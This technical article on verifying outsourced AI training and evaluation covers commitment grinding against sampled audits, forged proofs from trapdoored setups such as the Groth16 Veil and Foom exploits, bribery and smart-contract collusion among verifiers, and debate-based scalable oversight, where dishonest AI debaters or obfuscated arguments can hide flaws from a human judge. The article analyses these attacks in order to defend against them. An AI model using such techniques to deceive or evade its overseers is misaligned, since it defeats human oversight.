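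*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a way to derive randomness for training from the Merkle root of the committed data. The scheme makes the trainer commit in advance to using this randomness, to stop it from picking a convenient order for its data. However, a trainer that can change an unimportant detail of the data before committing gets a new root with each change, and so another chance at a convenient order.

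Sampled audits need many more draws if the prover derives the sample from its own commitment. A prover that skips 7,500 steps has to invent their states, so it can change the last few bytes of one state and recompute the root until the sample misses every skipped step. This takes about 1,000 attempts with five draws. With 20 draws, it takes about a trillion attempts, or 18 minutes at a billion attempts per second. With 50 draws, it takes about 2^100 attempts, which is infeasible.

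Re-running 50 steps costs only $400, although for the 8-billion-parameter model the verifier may have to download 9.6 terabytes of saved states. No affordable sample is large enough to stop the prover from hiding a single poisoned batch. Even a check of 9,990 of the 10,000 steps would miss that batch once in 1,000 times, so the prover would soon find a commitment that passes by trying different ones.

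### Forged setups

A prover and verifier can also cheat through the setup in proof systems whose public parameters come from secret numbers that someone is supposed to destroy.

A small commitment scheme shows why. To commit to a number m, the prover picks a random number r and publishes 2^m x 8^r modulo 23. The random factor hides m, and in a realistic version with enormous numbers, the prover can't later claim a different m. But 8 is 2^3, so the commitment equals 2^(m + 3r) modulo 23. A prover who knows this can commit to 5 with r = 4 and later open the same commitment as 2 with r = 5, because 5 + 12 and 2 + 15 are both 17 and the published value is 18 either way. The exponent 3 is the secret, or trapdoor. It is easy to find with numbers this small, but in a real system nobody could work it out from the public parameters.

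In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019), Lewis, Pereira and Teague found a trapdoor of this kind in Scytl and Swiss Post's internet voting system. The system shuffles encrypted votes so that nobody can link them to voters, and it publishes a proof that the shuffle didn't change any. An authority that knows the trapdoor can change votes and still produce a valid proof. To demonstrate this, they published a transcript in which the votes 2, 2, 3 and 7 went in and 2, 3, 3 and 7 came out, and the system's own checks accepted it. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, attributes the system's failures to mistakes in implementing its cryptography.

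In early 2026, an incorrect setup led to real thefts. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* traces them to Groth16, a widely used proof system. A Groth16 proof consists of three values, A, B and C. In simplified form, the verifier checks that:

A x B = αβ + Vγ + Cδ

V depends on the claim, and the Greek letters stand for secret numbers from the setup. The public key contains these numbers only in encoded form, so the verifier can test the equation without learning them. Someone who kept the numbers could pick any A and B and solve for C.

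The developers of two financial services, Veil and Foom, skipped the last step of the setup, which should have replaced a placeholder value for δ. This left δ equal to γ, so an attacker who knew no secrets could copy α and β from the public key as A and B, and set C to -V. The last two terms then cancel, and the equation holds for any claim.

Rekt's *Default Settings* (2026) reports that a thief stole all 2.9 ether held by Veil around 20 February. The thief made 29 withdrawals in one transaction, each with its own forged proof. Days later, hackers used the same flaw to empty Foom. Rekt counts this as a loss of $2.26 million, but zkSecurity, which employs one of the hackers, describes it as a rescue worth about $1.4 million, made to move the money before a thief could. Anybody could have noticed the two equal values in Foom's public key, and Foom had offered a bug bounty since June 2025.

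### Sharing the setup or doing without one

The usual protection is a ceremony in which many people contribute secret numbers one after another. As zkSecurity explains, the result is secure if at least one of them is honest and destroys their secret. A ceremony whose only participants are the prover, the verifier and their friends gives the regulator no assurance. If the regulator contributes a secret number, destroys it, and checks that the final parameters include its contribution, it doesn't have to trust the others. In Groth16, the second half of the ceremony applies to only one circuit, so a provider that changes its model's architecture has to repeat that half.

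A ceremony doesn't protect against mistakes in its own instructions. Zcash, a digital currency that hides the details of payments, launched in 2016 with parameters from such a ceremony. The Electric Coin Company (2019), which developed Zcash, later disclosed that the setup procedure in the research paper behind the system included computing some values that honest provers never needed. With these values, a cheating prover could turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another and create money from nothing. The company had published the values in the ceremony's transcript, so anyone who downloaded it could have forged proofs, even if every participant had destroyed their secrets.

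Ariel Gabizon, who worked for the company, found the flaw in March 2018, after other experts had missed it for years. The company took down the transcript, pretended to have deleted it by accident, and replaced the proof system that October. The company found no sign that anybody had used the flaw. Part of its evidence is that the total in the affected accounts never fell below zero, but a forger who withdrew less than other people had deposited would have passed that test.

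All of these failures began as errors, and there is no evidence that a prover and verifier planned any of them together. This is weak evidence about how common collusion is, because a proof forged with a secret that somebody kept looks the same as an honest one. A company caught with the secret could also claim to have forgotten to delete it.

A system without secret parameters avoids the problem. For the small commitment scheme, a beacon could choose the second base, so nobody knows its exponent. *Bitcoin Beacon* (2016) proposes drawing such public values from Bitcoin's record of transactions, which anyone can check afterwards. It also notes that a public source can't supply parameters that depend on secrets, as Groth16's do. The alternative is the earlier kind of commitment, built from Merkle trees and error-correcting codes. Its proofs are much larger than Groth16's 128 bytes, but a regulator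 would probably accept a few extra megabytes to avoid trusting the people who ran the setup.

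## Collusion among paid provers and verifiers

Proving that the fine-tuning run was done correctly would cost millions of dollars, so the client is more likely to pay people to check the work, but the prover can bribe them.

### The price of silence

Suppose the client re-runs 5 percent of its jobs and holds a deposit of 1,100,000 dollars from the prover, as in the earlier example. It hires a verifier to do the re-runs and promises it half of the deposit, 550,000 dollars, for exposing a false result. If the verifier reports a prover for cheating, the prover loses its fee and deposit, 1,200,000 dollars in total. The prover can therefore offer the verifier 600,000 dollars to keep quiet, which leaves both better off than a report would. Even if the client promised the verifier the whole deposit, the prover could offer more, because it would lose 100,000 dollars more from a report than the verifier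 would gain.

The possibility of a bribe also weakens the deterrent before anyone cheats. If the prover expects to be able to bribe the verifier for about 550,000 dollars, a 5 percent chance of an audit costs the prover 27,500 dollars on average. Skipping three quarters of the steps saves 60,000 dollars, so cheating is profitable again. To restore the deterrent with one verifier, the client has to raise the necessary bribe to 1,200,000 dollars. If the client still promises half of the deposit, the deposit has to be 2,400,000 dollars.

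Adding verifiers works better than raising the reward. Suppose three independent verifiers each find the fraud. Any of them could collect 550,000 dollars by being the only one to report, so each wants at least that much to stay silent. Silencing all three would cost 1,650,000 dollars, and the prover has only 1,200,000 at stake. In general, if the client promises a share x of the deposit D, on top of a fee F, the prover can't afford to silence n verifiers when:

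nxD > F + D

Bribing two verifiers who are each promised half would cost $1,100,000, which the prover can just afford. If the client promised each of them 60 percent, the price would rise to $1,320,000. This works even if the verifiers are dishonest, as long as they want the reward and decide separately.

Bribing all three verifiers becomes affordable again if two or more of them share an owner. A company that runs all three verifier accounts can collect the reward only once, so the prover can buy its silence for 550,000 dollars, the same as for a single verifier. If the company runs two of the three, the prover must pay 1,100,000 dollars in total, which it can still afford. The total is the same if the prover secretly owns one of the verifiers and has to pay only the other two.

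A binding side contract lets the prover buy the verifiers' silence for even less. Before the job starts, the verifiers have no fraud to report, and they would earn no reward if the job were honest. The prover can therefore offer each of them 10,000 dollars to sign a contract that requires a deposit of 600,000 dollars, returned only if nobody reports the prover. A verifier who then reports gains 550,000 dollars but loses the deposit and the bribe. Reporting under another name doesn't help, because any report forfeits the deposits. The prover spends 30,000 dollars on bribes and keeps the other 30,000 it saved.

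No court would enforce an agreement to collude, but the parties can enforce it with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds their money and pays it out automatically under rules they set in advance.

### Paying a traitor

The Minimal Refereed Mechanism of Kong and colleagues pays a prover double for exposing its partner, but it fails if the two can sign a contract to collude. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) tries to solve this problem by rewarding a party that joins a conspiracy and then betrays it.

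In their Prisoner's Contract, a client hires two cloud companies to do the same job. Suppose the client offers each company 100,000 dollars for the fine-tuning run and takes a deposit of 300,000 dollars from each. If the results match, the client pays both companies and returns their deposits. If the results differ, a trusted referee re-runs the whole job for a fee of 210,000 dollars. A company that cheated loses its deposit. If the other company was honest, it receives its normal payment plus what remains of the cheat's deposit after the referee's fee.

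Dong and colleagues assume that fabricating a result costs nothing. Two companies that submit the same fabricated model then earn 100,000 dollars each. But a company that trains honestly while its partner cheats earns 110,000 dollars, so each has a reason to break the agreement. This incentive holds as long as the deposit exceeds the combined cost of the job and the referee's fee, which is 290,000 dollars in this example.

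The Colluder's Contract removes that temptation. One company, the ringleader, offers the other a bribe of 10,000 dollars, and each deposits 410,000 dollars in a smart contract. A company that doesn't submit the agreed false model forfeits its deposit to the other. The forfeit has to exceed 400,000 dollars for each company to do better by keeping the agreement, whatever the other does.

The client could offer an even larger reward for an honest result, but the companies could then raise the forfeit. The Traitor's Contract avoids this contest by letting the follower keep its promise to the ringleader and report it at the same time:

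1. The follower waits until the ringleader has signed the Colluder's Contract. If it reported earlier, the ringleader could back out, and the report would turn out to be false.
2. It reports the plan to the client, signs the Traitor's Contract and puts down 210,000 dollars to cover the referee's fee. Only then does it sign the Colluder's Contract.
3. It submits the agreed false model under the Prisoner's Contract, so it doesn't break its promise to the ringleader. It also trains the real model and delivers that under the Traitor's Contract.
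4. The client calls in the referee, who finds that both companies submitted a false model, and both lose their deposits.
5. The client returns the follower's 210,000 dollars and pays it another 490,000, which replaces its lost deposit and leaves 190,000 on top.

After paying 80,000 dollars for the training and collecting the ringleader's bribe, the follower makes 120,000. The table shows each company's profit:

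| Contracts in force | What the companies do | Ringleader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's | both train honestly | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Prisoner's | both submit the false model | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Prisoner's | only the follower trains honestly | -$300,000 | $110,000 |
| Prisoner's and Colluder's | both submit the false model | $90,000 | $110,000 |
| Prisoner's and Colluder's | only the follower trains honestly | $110,000 | -$300,000 |
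| All three | both submit the false model, and the follower reports it | -$310,000 | $120,000 |

The follower does best by joining the conspiracy and reporting it. The ringleader can predict this, so it never proposes the conspiracy. Dong and colleagues prove that honesty by both companies is the only sequential equilibrium, a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium in which every choice must be the player's best at the time it is made. If a company does conspire, the client still gets the correct model. The client also pays only 100,000 dollars overall, because the two forfeited deposits cover most of the referee's fee and the traitor's reward. A company that falsely reports a conspiracy loses its 210,000-dollar deposit.

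Dong and colleagues argue that another side contract would be pointless, because once the referee steps in, a company's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. But the side contract they analyse bases its penalties on the results the companies submit. A different side contract could destroy both companies' forfeits whenever the client calls in the referee. After two matching results, the client would have no reason to call in the referee unless a company had reported the collusion. A follower who reported would therefore lose 410,000 dollars, leaving it with a net loss of 290,000 instead of the 110,000 it could have made by staying quiet. The client could raise the traitor's reward by the amount of the forfeit, but that would bring back the contest that the Traitor's Contract was supposed to end.

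The scheme also requires the two companies to have different owners, because a single owner would have nobody to betray. The client must be honest, the referee must be trustworthy, and there can be no outside payments, such as one from the client's rival for a wrong result. Dong and colleagues suggest that a larger deposit could offset outside payments, but the client would need to know how large they were. Their contracts also treat honest mistakes as cheating, so a company with a faulty GPU could lose 300,000 dollars.

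The referee's fee could be much lower than the researchers assume. The traitor has trained the real model, so its true trace can be compared with the ringleader's false one, and a dispute game like Verde's could settle the dispute by running a single operation. If that cut the fee to 10,000 dollars, a deposit of just over 90,000 dollars would be enough. When the researchers ran the contracts on Ethereum, the transaction fees came to less than a dollar per contract. That test showed that the programs work, but not how companies would respond to them.

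### Burned deposits and shrinking jackpots

TrueBit lets anyone open as many accounts as they can fund, so two accounts may belong to the same person. A prover who expects to be caught could use a second account to challenge itself and collect the reward. If the whole deposit went to the challenger, the prover would get all of it back.

Teutsch and Reitwießner therefore give challengers at most half of the deposit. The rest repays the client's tax and goes into the jackpot pool. With a deposit of 1,100,000 dollars, a prover who challenges itself recovers no more than 550,000 and loses at least 650,000, including the fee. This rule weakens the defence against bribery, because reducing the reward to make self-reporting more expensive also makes verifiers cheaper to bribe. At one half, a prover facing a single verifier can avoid the full penalty by bribing the verifier for about 550,000 dollars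 or by reporting itself at a loss of 650,000, and either amount is only about half of what the client meant to take.

TrueBit pays a jackpot to verifiers who challenge one of its forced errors. If challengers split a fixed jackpot equally, a cartel could take most of it by challenging from dozens of accounts. Honest verifiers would then earn less and might stop checking.

To prevent this, the total payout halves with each additional challenger. Suppose a cartel challenges from k accounts, n other verifiers also challenge, and the full jackpot is J. The cartel receives:

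k/(n + k) × J/2^(n + k - 1)

Adding one more account multiplies this amount by:

(k + 1)/k × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) × 1/2

The first fraction is at most 2 and the second is less than 1, so the product is less than 1. Every extra account therefore reduces the cartel's income. The published derivation gives the cartel's share as k/n instead of k/(n + k), but the conclusion holds with the correct share.

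The paper also states the rule in a more generous form, in which each challenger, and not the whole group, receives J/2^(n + k - 1). With a jackpot of 40,000 dollars and one honest challenger, the cartel would receive these amounts:

| Cartel's accounts | Fixed jackpot, shared equally | Total payout halves | Each challenger's payout halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $26,667 | $6,667 | $20,000 |
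| 3 | $30,000 | $3,750 | $15,000 |

Under the generous version, a second account earns nothing extra and a third loses money, so that version would also discourage a cartel.

However, halving makes it more expensive to reward honest checking. TrueBit automatically counts the prover as a challenger of its own forced error, so an independent verifier who finds the error always has to share the jackpot. That verifier receives $20,000 of a $40,000 jackpot under the generous version and $10,000 under the strict one. To cover 1,000 checks at $40 each, the jackpot has to be $80,000 under the generous version or $160,000 under the strict one.

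TrueBit also tries to stop people from winning jackpots without checking anything. The deposit must exceed the expected jackpot for each task, so a cartel that submits false results for every task, or challenges every result, loses money over time. Verifiers first publish their decisions as hashes. They can publish a meaningless hash when they have found no error, so someone hoping to copy a real challenge can't tell which hashes contain one.

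### Testing TrueBit's 99 percent

An attacker can use the halving rule to drive out honest verifiers. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe an attacker who checks tasks until it finds a forced error, then challenges it from a hundred accounts, which shrinks the jackpot to almost nothing. The attacker gets its deposits back because the challenges are correct. After this happens a few times, other verifiers may leave, and the attacker can then submit the false result it cares about.

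The proposed defence is for verifiers to pick tasks at random, so that the attacker can't predict or influence which ones they check. Suppose the tax pays for six verifiers per task and the attacker holds at most a sixth of the verifiers' deposits. That leaves an average of five honest verifiers per task. With n tasks open at once, the chance that all 5n verifiers pick other tasks is:

(1 - 1/n)^(5n) < e^-5 = 0.0067

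This gives the paper's estimate that somebody will check a false result more than 99 percent of the time. An attacker would need about 148 attempts, on average, to get one false result through, and would forfeit about $160 million in deposits at the running example's prices.

The arithmetic is right, but the estimate assumes that the honest verifiers stay, and the attack is meant to drive them away. If the average number of honest verifiers per task falls from five to two, the chance that at least one of them checks drops to 86 percent, and with an average of one it is 63 percent. An attacker who buys half of the verifier accounts instead of a sixth leaves an average of three honest verifiers per task and a 95 percent chance of a check.

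The estimate also assumes that a verifier who checks a result will find the error. That is reasonable when each verifier re-runs the whole job, but five full re-runs cost 400,000 dollars, the bottom of TrueBit's estimated tax range. If each verifier samples only five steps to save money, the five together would find a single poisoned batch about once in 400 attempts.

The 99 percent figure also holds only if a verifier who finds the error reports it. Paying five separately owned verifiers one by one to stay silent would be too expensive, but they could all have signed a side contract beforehand.

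### Committees and the rules they vote by

Many schemes avoid volunteers by drawing a committee at random and accepting the majority's verdict. OVIG, for example, needs most of its committee to be honest. But an honest majority in the pool doesn't guarantee one on the committee. If 30 percent of a large pool colludes, the risks are:

| Committee size | Colluders have a majority | Every member colludes | At least one member colludes |
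|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 0.24% | 83.2% |
| 7 | 12.6% | 0.02% | 91.8% |
| 21 | 2.6% | about 1 in 100 billion | 99.9% |

Colluders on a seven-member committee can pass a false result by majority vote in about one case in eight. If the client requires all seven members to approve a result, that falls to about one in 4,600. But under that rule a single colluder can block an honest prover's result, and the committee includes at least one colluder 92 percent of the time.

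A dispute game removes the need to choose between these risks, because a member's objection doesn't decide the outcome by itself. The committee then protects the client unless every member colludes, and colluders can delay an honest result but can't overturn it. A dispute game is therefore a much better use of a committee than a vote, if the job is deterministic enough for the game to work.

The client should draw the committee after the prover has committed to its trace, using public randomness that neither of them controls. A prover who knows the committee before it starts training can work honestly when most members are honest and skip steps when they aren't. With a committee of seven, this would save the prover an average of $7,560 per job without any risk of losing its deposit.

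Even a minority of colluders can make fraud harder to detect. When a prover disguises a skipped step as a flag in the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, each honest verifier has a 1/2 chance of contradicting the prover, and at least three of the five verifiers must do so to expose the fraud. With no colluders, the probability of exposure is 1/2. A colluder always agrees with the prover, so with one colluder, at least three of the four honest verifiers must disagree, and the probability falls to 5/16. With two colluders, all three honest verifiers must disagree, and it falls to 1/8.

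Zhao and colleagues calculate that verifiers would have to check 60 percent more stages to make up for one colluder and 300 percent more for two. In the running example, 99.9 percent confidence requires checking 15 steps with no colluders, 26 with one and 71 with two. The total payment to the verifiers rises from about $1,320 with no colluders to $2,290 with one and $6,250 with two. If three of the five collude, no number of checks is enough.

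Another approach is to allow appeals. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* starts with a single random verifier. If its answer differs from the prover's, the prover can send the disputed input to two more random verifiers, who reverse the verdict if they both support the prover. The other side can then appeal in the same way, and appeals can continue until every verifier in the pool has voted. An honest party eventually wins if more than half of the pool isn't colluding, and the loser pays for the extra checks.

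Appeals are practical for a single video frame, which is what the paper tested, or for one training step. They would cost 160,000 dollars a round if the new verifiers had to repeat the whole fine-tuning run. They also don't help if the first verifier colludes with the prover, because the two submit matching answers and nobody appeals. To prevent this, the scheme hides the prover's and verifier's identities from each other, which makes it hard for strangers to strike a deal during the job. The paper calls this ad-hoc collusion. Against planned collusion, where the parties already know each other, the scheme relies mainly on choosing the verifier at random. If 30 percent of the pool were colluding with the prover, the draw would pick one of them 30 percent of the time.

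### Who is in the pool

These percentages depend on how the client counts verifiers. Suppose a pool has 100 accounts and a cartel owns 30 of them. If the cartel opens another 41, it gains a majority, and its chance of controlling a committee of seven rises from 12.6 percent to about one half. Larger committees then increase the cartel's chance of control, because they are more likely to have the same majority as the pool.

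A deposit for each account discourages this less than its size suggests, because the cartel gets the money back when it leaves unless somebody proves that it cheated. If each account needs a 10,000-dollar deposit, the extra 41 accounts tie up 410,000 dollars, but borrowing that sum for a month at 10 percent annual interest costs about 3,400 dollars. The edge-computing paper recommends that a trusted body check the identity of every new verifier. The check must establish who owns each company, since one investor can register several companies as easily as several accounts.

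### What pollution auditors did

The evidence for these mechanisms comes mostly from proofs and simulations, but a field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how paid verifiers behave in practice. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay their own private auditors to measure their pollution, just as a prover might hire a verifier to satisfy a regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher.

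The two-year experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat, that were subject to the audit rules. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. 3ie (2019), an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, describes what changed:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
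- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent agencies made back-checks, which means that they visited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Reporting improved under the new system, and pollution fell. The fall in pollution suggests that plants had been relying on lenient audits, and that some polluted less once they could no longer expect them.

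The experiment tested these changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. It also covered audits of smokestacks and waste water, and a technology company may have more money for bribes than a factory. But the conflict of interest it exposed doesn't depend on what the auditor measures. A verifier who earns 1,000 dollars for each of 50 jobs a year from the same prover stands to lose 50,000 dollars a year by failing that prover, so the prover gets the benefit of a bribe without offering one. Random assignment and payment from a central pool remove that pressure, and a regulator could introduce both without new cryptography.

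Back-checks should work even better for computation than for emissions audits, because a deterministic training step gives the same result every time, as long as the prover has kept its states. A plant's emissions can change between the auditor's visit and the back-check, so a difference between the two readings doesn't prove that the auditor lied.

Suppose a verifier takes a 30,000-dollar bribe to approve a run with 7,500 skipped steps. The regulator back-checks a tenth of all jobs by re-running five random steps of each, which costs an average of 4 dollars per job across all jobs. The bribe isn't worthwhile if the verifier loses more than about 300,000 dollars when a back-check exposes it. If the regulator back-checks every job, a penalty of just over 30,000 dollars is enough, but the checks cost 40 dollars per job. At that price, the regulator hardly needs the verifier, unless the regulator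 can't handle 96-gigabyte states or the client won't let it see the data.

Random assignment and central payment don't prevent collusion between a prover and a verifier with the same owner. If one investor owns the prover and several of the verifiers, the assignment will sometimes pair the prover with one of them, and the two will share an interest no matter who pays the verifier's fee. The back-checks can still expose a false report, provided the investor doesn't also own the back-checker.

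### The same mistake without an agreement

Provers and verifiers can also give the same wrong answer without communicating. Woodcock and colleagues call this a major drawback of repeating a computation on several clouds, which often run the same hardware and software.

Suppose a bug spoils one job in 100. If five verifiers use independently written software, each with its own bug of this kind, three or more will be wrong together on about one job in 100,000, and their wrong answers probably won't match. If all five use the same faulty library, they will give the same wrong answer on one job in 100. On those jobs they would outvote a sixth verifier with correct software, and many of these schemes would also fine that verifier.

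None of the payments in this section helps with such an error, because there is no conspiracy to betray and a verifier who believes the result is correct has nothing to report. A referee who uses the same library will confirm the mistake. A saboteur could corrupt every prover's and verifier's results without bribing anyone by planting a flaw in software they all use.

Measures that make honest runs agree can increase this risk. Two companies that use the same type of GPU and the same software will share any flaw in either. RepOps allows different GPUs, but every run still uses the same library. Because RepOps fixes the order of operations, a second team could write its own version of the library to the same rules and should get the same bits. The client could then have each prover use a different version, or use the second version for its random re-runs. A mismatch would reveal a bug in one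 of the versions, although both teams could still misread the rules in the same way.

Hiring verifiers from different companies therefore isn't enough. The client also has to ask what software they run, which hardware they rent and, if they use an AI model to judge the output, whether that model is a copy of the one that produced it.

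## Checking work that depends on human judgement or a trained verifier

Proofs, disputes and sampled audits rely on steps that a machine can recompute, but some work has no such steps. Suppose the client fine-tuned its model to draft contracts and wants to know how well it does. To test it, a lawyer has to judge whether each of 10,000 clauses from the model is acceptable, which would cost 50,000 dollars at 5 dollars a clause. The prover offers to have an AI system predict the lawyer's judgements and report the result. The client wants to check the report without paying for all 10,000 judgements. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight.

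### Why ordinary proofs fail

Sum-check needs a formula for every part of a computation, because the verifier evaluates the resulting polynomial at random points that don't correspond to any actual gate. A lawyer's judgement has no such formula, so a lawyer can say whether clause 7 is acceptable but can't give a value at a random point between clauses.

Theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. An oracle can also represent a laboratory test or a web search. Ordinarily, a fast verifier can check any computation that fits in a moderate amount of memory, however long it runs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem behind this result is false for computations that consult an oracle.

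The prover could treat the lawyer's answers as inputs and prove that the result follows from them. The proof would expose a mistake in adding them up, but the verifier would still have to ask the lawyer to find out whether they would have given those answers.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no proof system can avoid this for every computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that the problem arises when a result depends on every answer being right. Suppose the model passes only if all 10,000 clauses are acceptable. The prover can hide one bad clause, and a verifier who re-checks 100 clauses has a 1 percent chance of finding it, the same as for a single poisoned batch.

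### Debate

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed adding a second AI system that has a reason to expose the first one's lies. In a debate, two provers argue for opposite answers before a judge with little time. For example, if the judge is a lawyer checking a long contract and one prover says that clause 6,214 is bad, the lawyer reads only that clause. A debate is a dispute game in which a person rather than a machine settles the last step.

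The 2018 analysis shows that debate works even when the computation consults an oracle. But it lets the debaters use unlimited computing power, and the honest one may need an exponential number of steps to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define doubly-efficient debate, which limits the work on both sides:

- The honest debater's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.
- The verifier does far less work than the debaters and puts few questions to the judge, ideally a fixed number.
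- If the claim is true, its defender wins with a probability above 1/2, whatever the opponent does. If the claim is false, its defender wins with a probability below 1/2. Both conditions hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

In the simplest protocol, debater A writes out every step of the work, including its predictions of the lawyer's answers. Debater B names one step as wrong, and the verifier checks only that step, which takes at most one question to the lawyer. For work with T steps and questions of length l, the debaters' time grows as T log T and the verifier's only as l log T.

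The verifier in this protocol can inspect individual steps and question copies of each debater that can't communicate with one another. In practice, a copy could be the same model with the earlier messages removed. Without this cross-examination, the debaters have to use bisection to find the disputed step, and the verifier's time grows with the memory the computation uses.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol for uncertain judgements. In their example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A predicts that 75 percent of reviewers would find a clear flaw in one study. A and B together draw a random number between 0 and 1, and the study counts as flawed if the number is at most 0.75. If B objects to the prediction, the verifier asks many people, and A loses if the share who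 see a flaw is too far from 75 percent.

The number of people needed doesn't grow with the length of the work, but it can still be very large. It depends on K, which measures how strongly a small shift in the judgements can affect the final answer. With K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the verifier has to measure the share to within one part in 600, which takes about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A practical version would have to accept a much looser test. The protocol also guarantees only that the honest side wins 60 percent of the time, so the verifier has to repeat the debate and take the majority result.

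During training, people answer only the verifier's questions, and the debaters predict the other answers. Once the models are in use, people answer no questions. The client trusts A's output unless B objects, so the check works only if B's silence means that B looked for errors and found none.

The theorems show that an honest debater can win, but not that either debater will be honest. Chen and colleagues point out that the two models need equal abilities and a proper incentive to debate, and that one of them has to be truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledged that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Doubly-efficient debate also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that a person with enough time could check the work step by step.

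### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

If an argument contains steps that are too hard for the debaters themselves, an honest debater can lose. Barnes and Christiano named this problem "obfuscated arguments" in 2020.

Suppose A splits a false claim into 100 smaller claims and says they are all true. One is false, but neither A nor B can find it in a reasonable time. B may know that the conclusion is wrong, but to win it has to name the false smaller claim. If B guesses, it has a one in 100 chance of being right. Otherwise the debate moves on to a true claim, and B loses. If A splits the false claim the same way in the next round, B's chance falls to one in 10,000. The judge can't accept B's complaint that there is a flaw somewhere, because B could make that complaint about any sound argument.

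*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has B estimate the probability that each part is true, instead of naming the false part. In the example, B can say 99 percent for all 100 parts. A then has to pick one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. If A can't tell the false part from the true ones either, it can't know which estimate to attack. A could hide a flaw again in the next round, but for a simple obfuscated argument with q parts, B's probability would then be off by at most 1/q^2, or one in 10,000 here. Small errors can still add up over a long argument, so the method suits questions whose answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates.

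### A single prover, when the result tolerates errors

Chen and colleagues do without the second debater by restricting the kind of task. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their simplest protocol for such computations has four steps:

1. The prover does the work and commits, with a Merkle tree, to every question and answer.
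2. It gives a succinct proof that the result follows from those answers. This part consults no oracle, so ordinary proofs work.
3. The verifier opens randomly chosen entries and puts those questions to the judge.
4. The verifier rejects the result if any of the judge's answers differs from the prover's.

If more than a share ε of the answers are false, the probability that k random checks all miss them is at most (1 - ε)^k. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks. For a result that stays correct when 1 percent of the answers are wrong, that is 200 checks. If more than 1 percent are wrong, all 200 checks miss the errors at most 13.5 percent of the time. About 460 checks bring this below 1 percent. In the contract example, 460 checks would cost 2,300 dollars instead of 50,000. A contract with a million clauses would need the same number of checks.

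If the client only wants to know what share of the clauses are acceptable, it doesn't need a prover. It could have the lawyer judge a random sample and estimate the share from that. The protocol is more useful when the answers determine later questions, for example when the lawyer's view of one clause decides which other clauses matter.

Chen and colleagues also give protocols with statistical soundness, which don't rely on a Merkle tree to stop the prover changing its answers. These protocols use a tool that shows only that some list of answers close to the true one leads to the claimed result. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover could exploit this by using one slightly false list to justify the result and a different one to justify the later questions.

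To close the loophole, the prover starts by sending a short checksum of each list of questions and answers, designed so that two different lists close to the true one never share a checksum. Suppose there are five yes-or-no questions, and the prover can get away with at most one false answer. The checksum can then be the sum of the numbers of the questions answered "yes". If the true answers are yes, no, yes, yes, no, the sum is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. Changing answer 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 gives 7, 10, 5, 4 or 13, respectively. A prover that sends 10 has committed to a false answer to question 2 and can't switch to another list later. For 10,000 yes-or-no answers with up to 100 errors, the construction in the paper needs 200 numbers of 14 bits each, or 350 bytes. The checksum is longer in the full protocol because it also covers the questions.

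The table compares how many questions each version puts to the judge. The soundness error in the first two rows is 2^-σ. The variable d is the number of levels of questions, where each level may depend on answers from earlier levels.

| Setting | Which provers it covers | Questions to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | any | proportional to σ/ε |
| Robust, dependent questions | any | roughly proportional to σd/ε |
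| Robust, with a Merkle tree | those with limited computing power | 2/ε |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | those with limited computing power | 1 |

The last row needs no robustness. If a database is turned into a low-degree polynomial, the verifier needs the polynomial's value at only one random point. That point usually doesn't match any entry, so someone trustworthy has to compute the value from the whole database. This doesn't work for a person's judgement, which has no such value to compute.

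### Whether human judgements tolerate errors

Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistaken answers could reverse doesn't mean much. They also suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

However, many important results depend on a few details. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who also use contracts as their example, mention companies and governments that lost millions of dollars because of misplaced commas. A client who needs every clause to be acceptable can't make the task robust by asking more people. If it asks five people about each of the 10,000 clauses, the prover can hide a bad clause by falsifying three of the 50,000 answers. That is 0.006 percent, less than the 0.01 percent it had to falsify when the client asked one person.

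A pass mark is easier to make robust, although it has borderline cases. If the model needs 9,000 acceptable clauses and has exactly 9,000, a single error reverses the result. The client can therefore require the prover to report at least 9,100. If no more than 100 answers are false, at least 9,000 clauses really are acceptable.

When later questions depend on earlier answers, one false answer can misdirect the whole review. That answer counts as one error under the definition of robustness, however many later questions it changes, and the prover can choose which answer to falsify. A review that starts by deciding which country's law applies is therefore unlikely to be robust.

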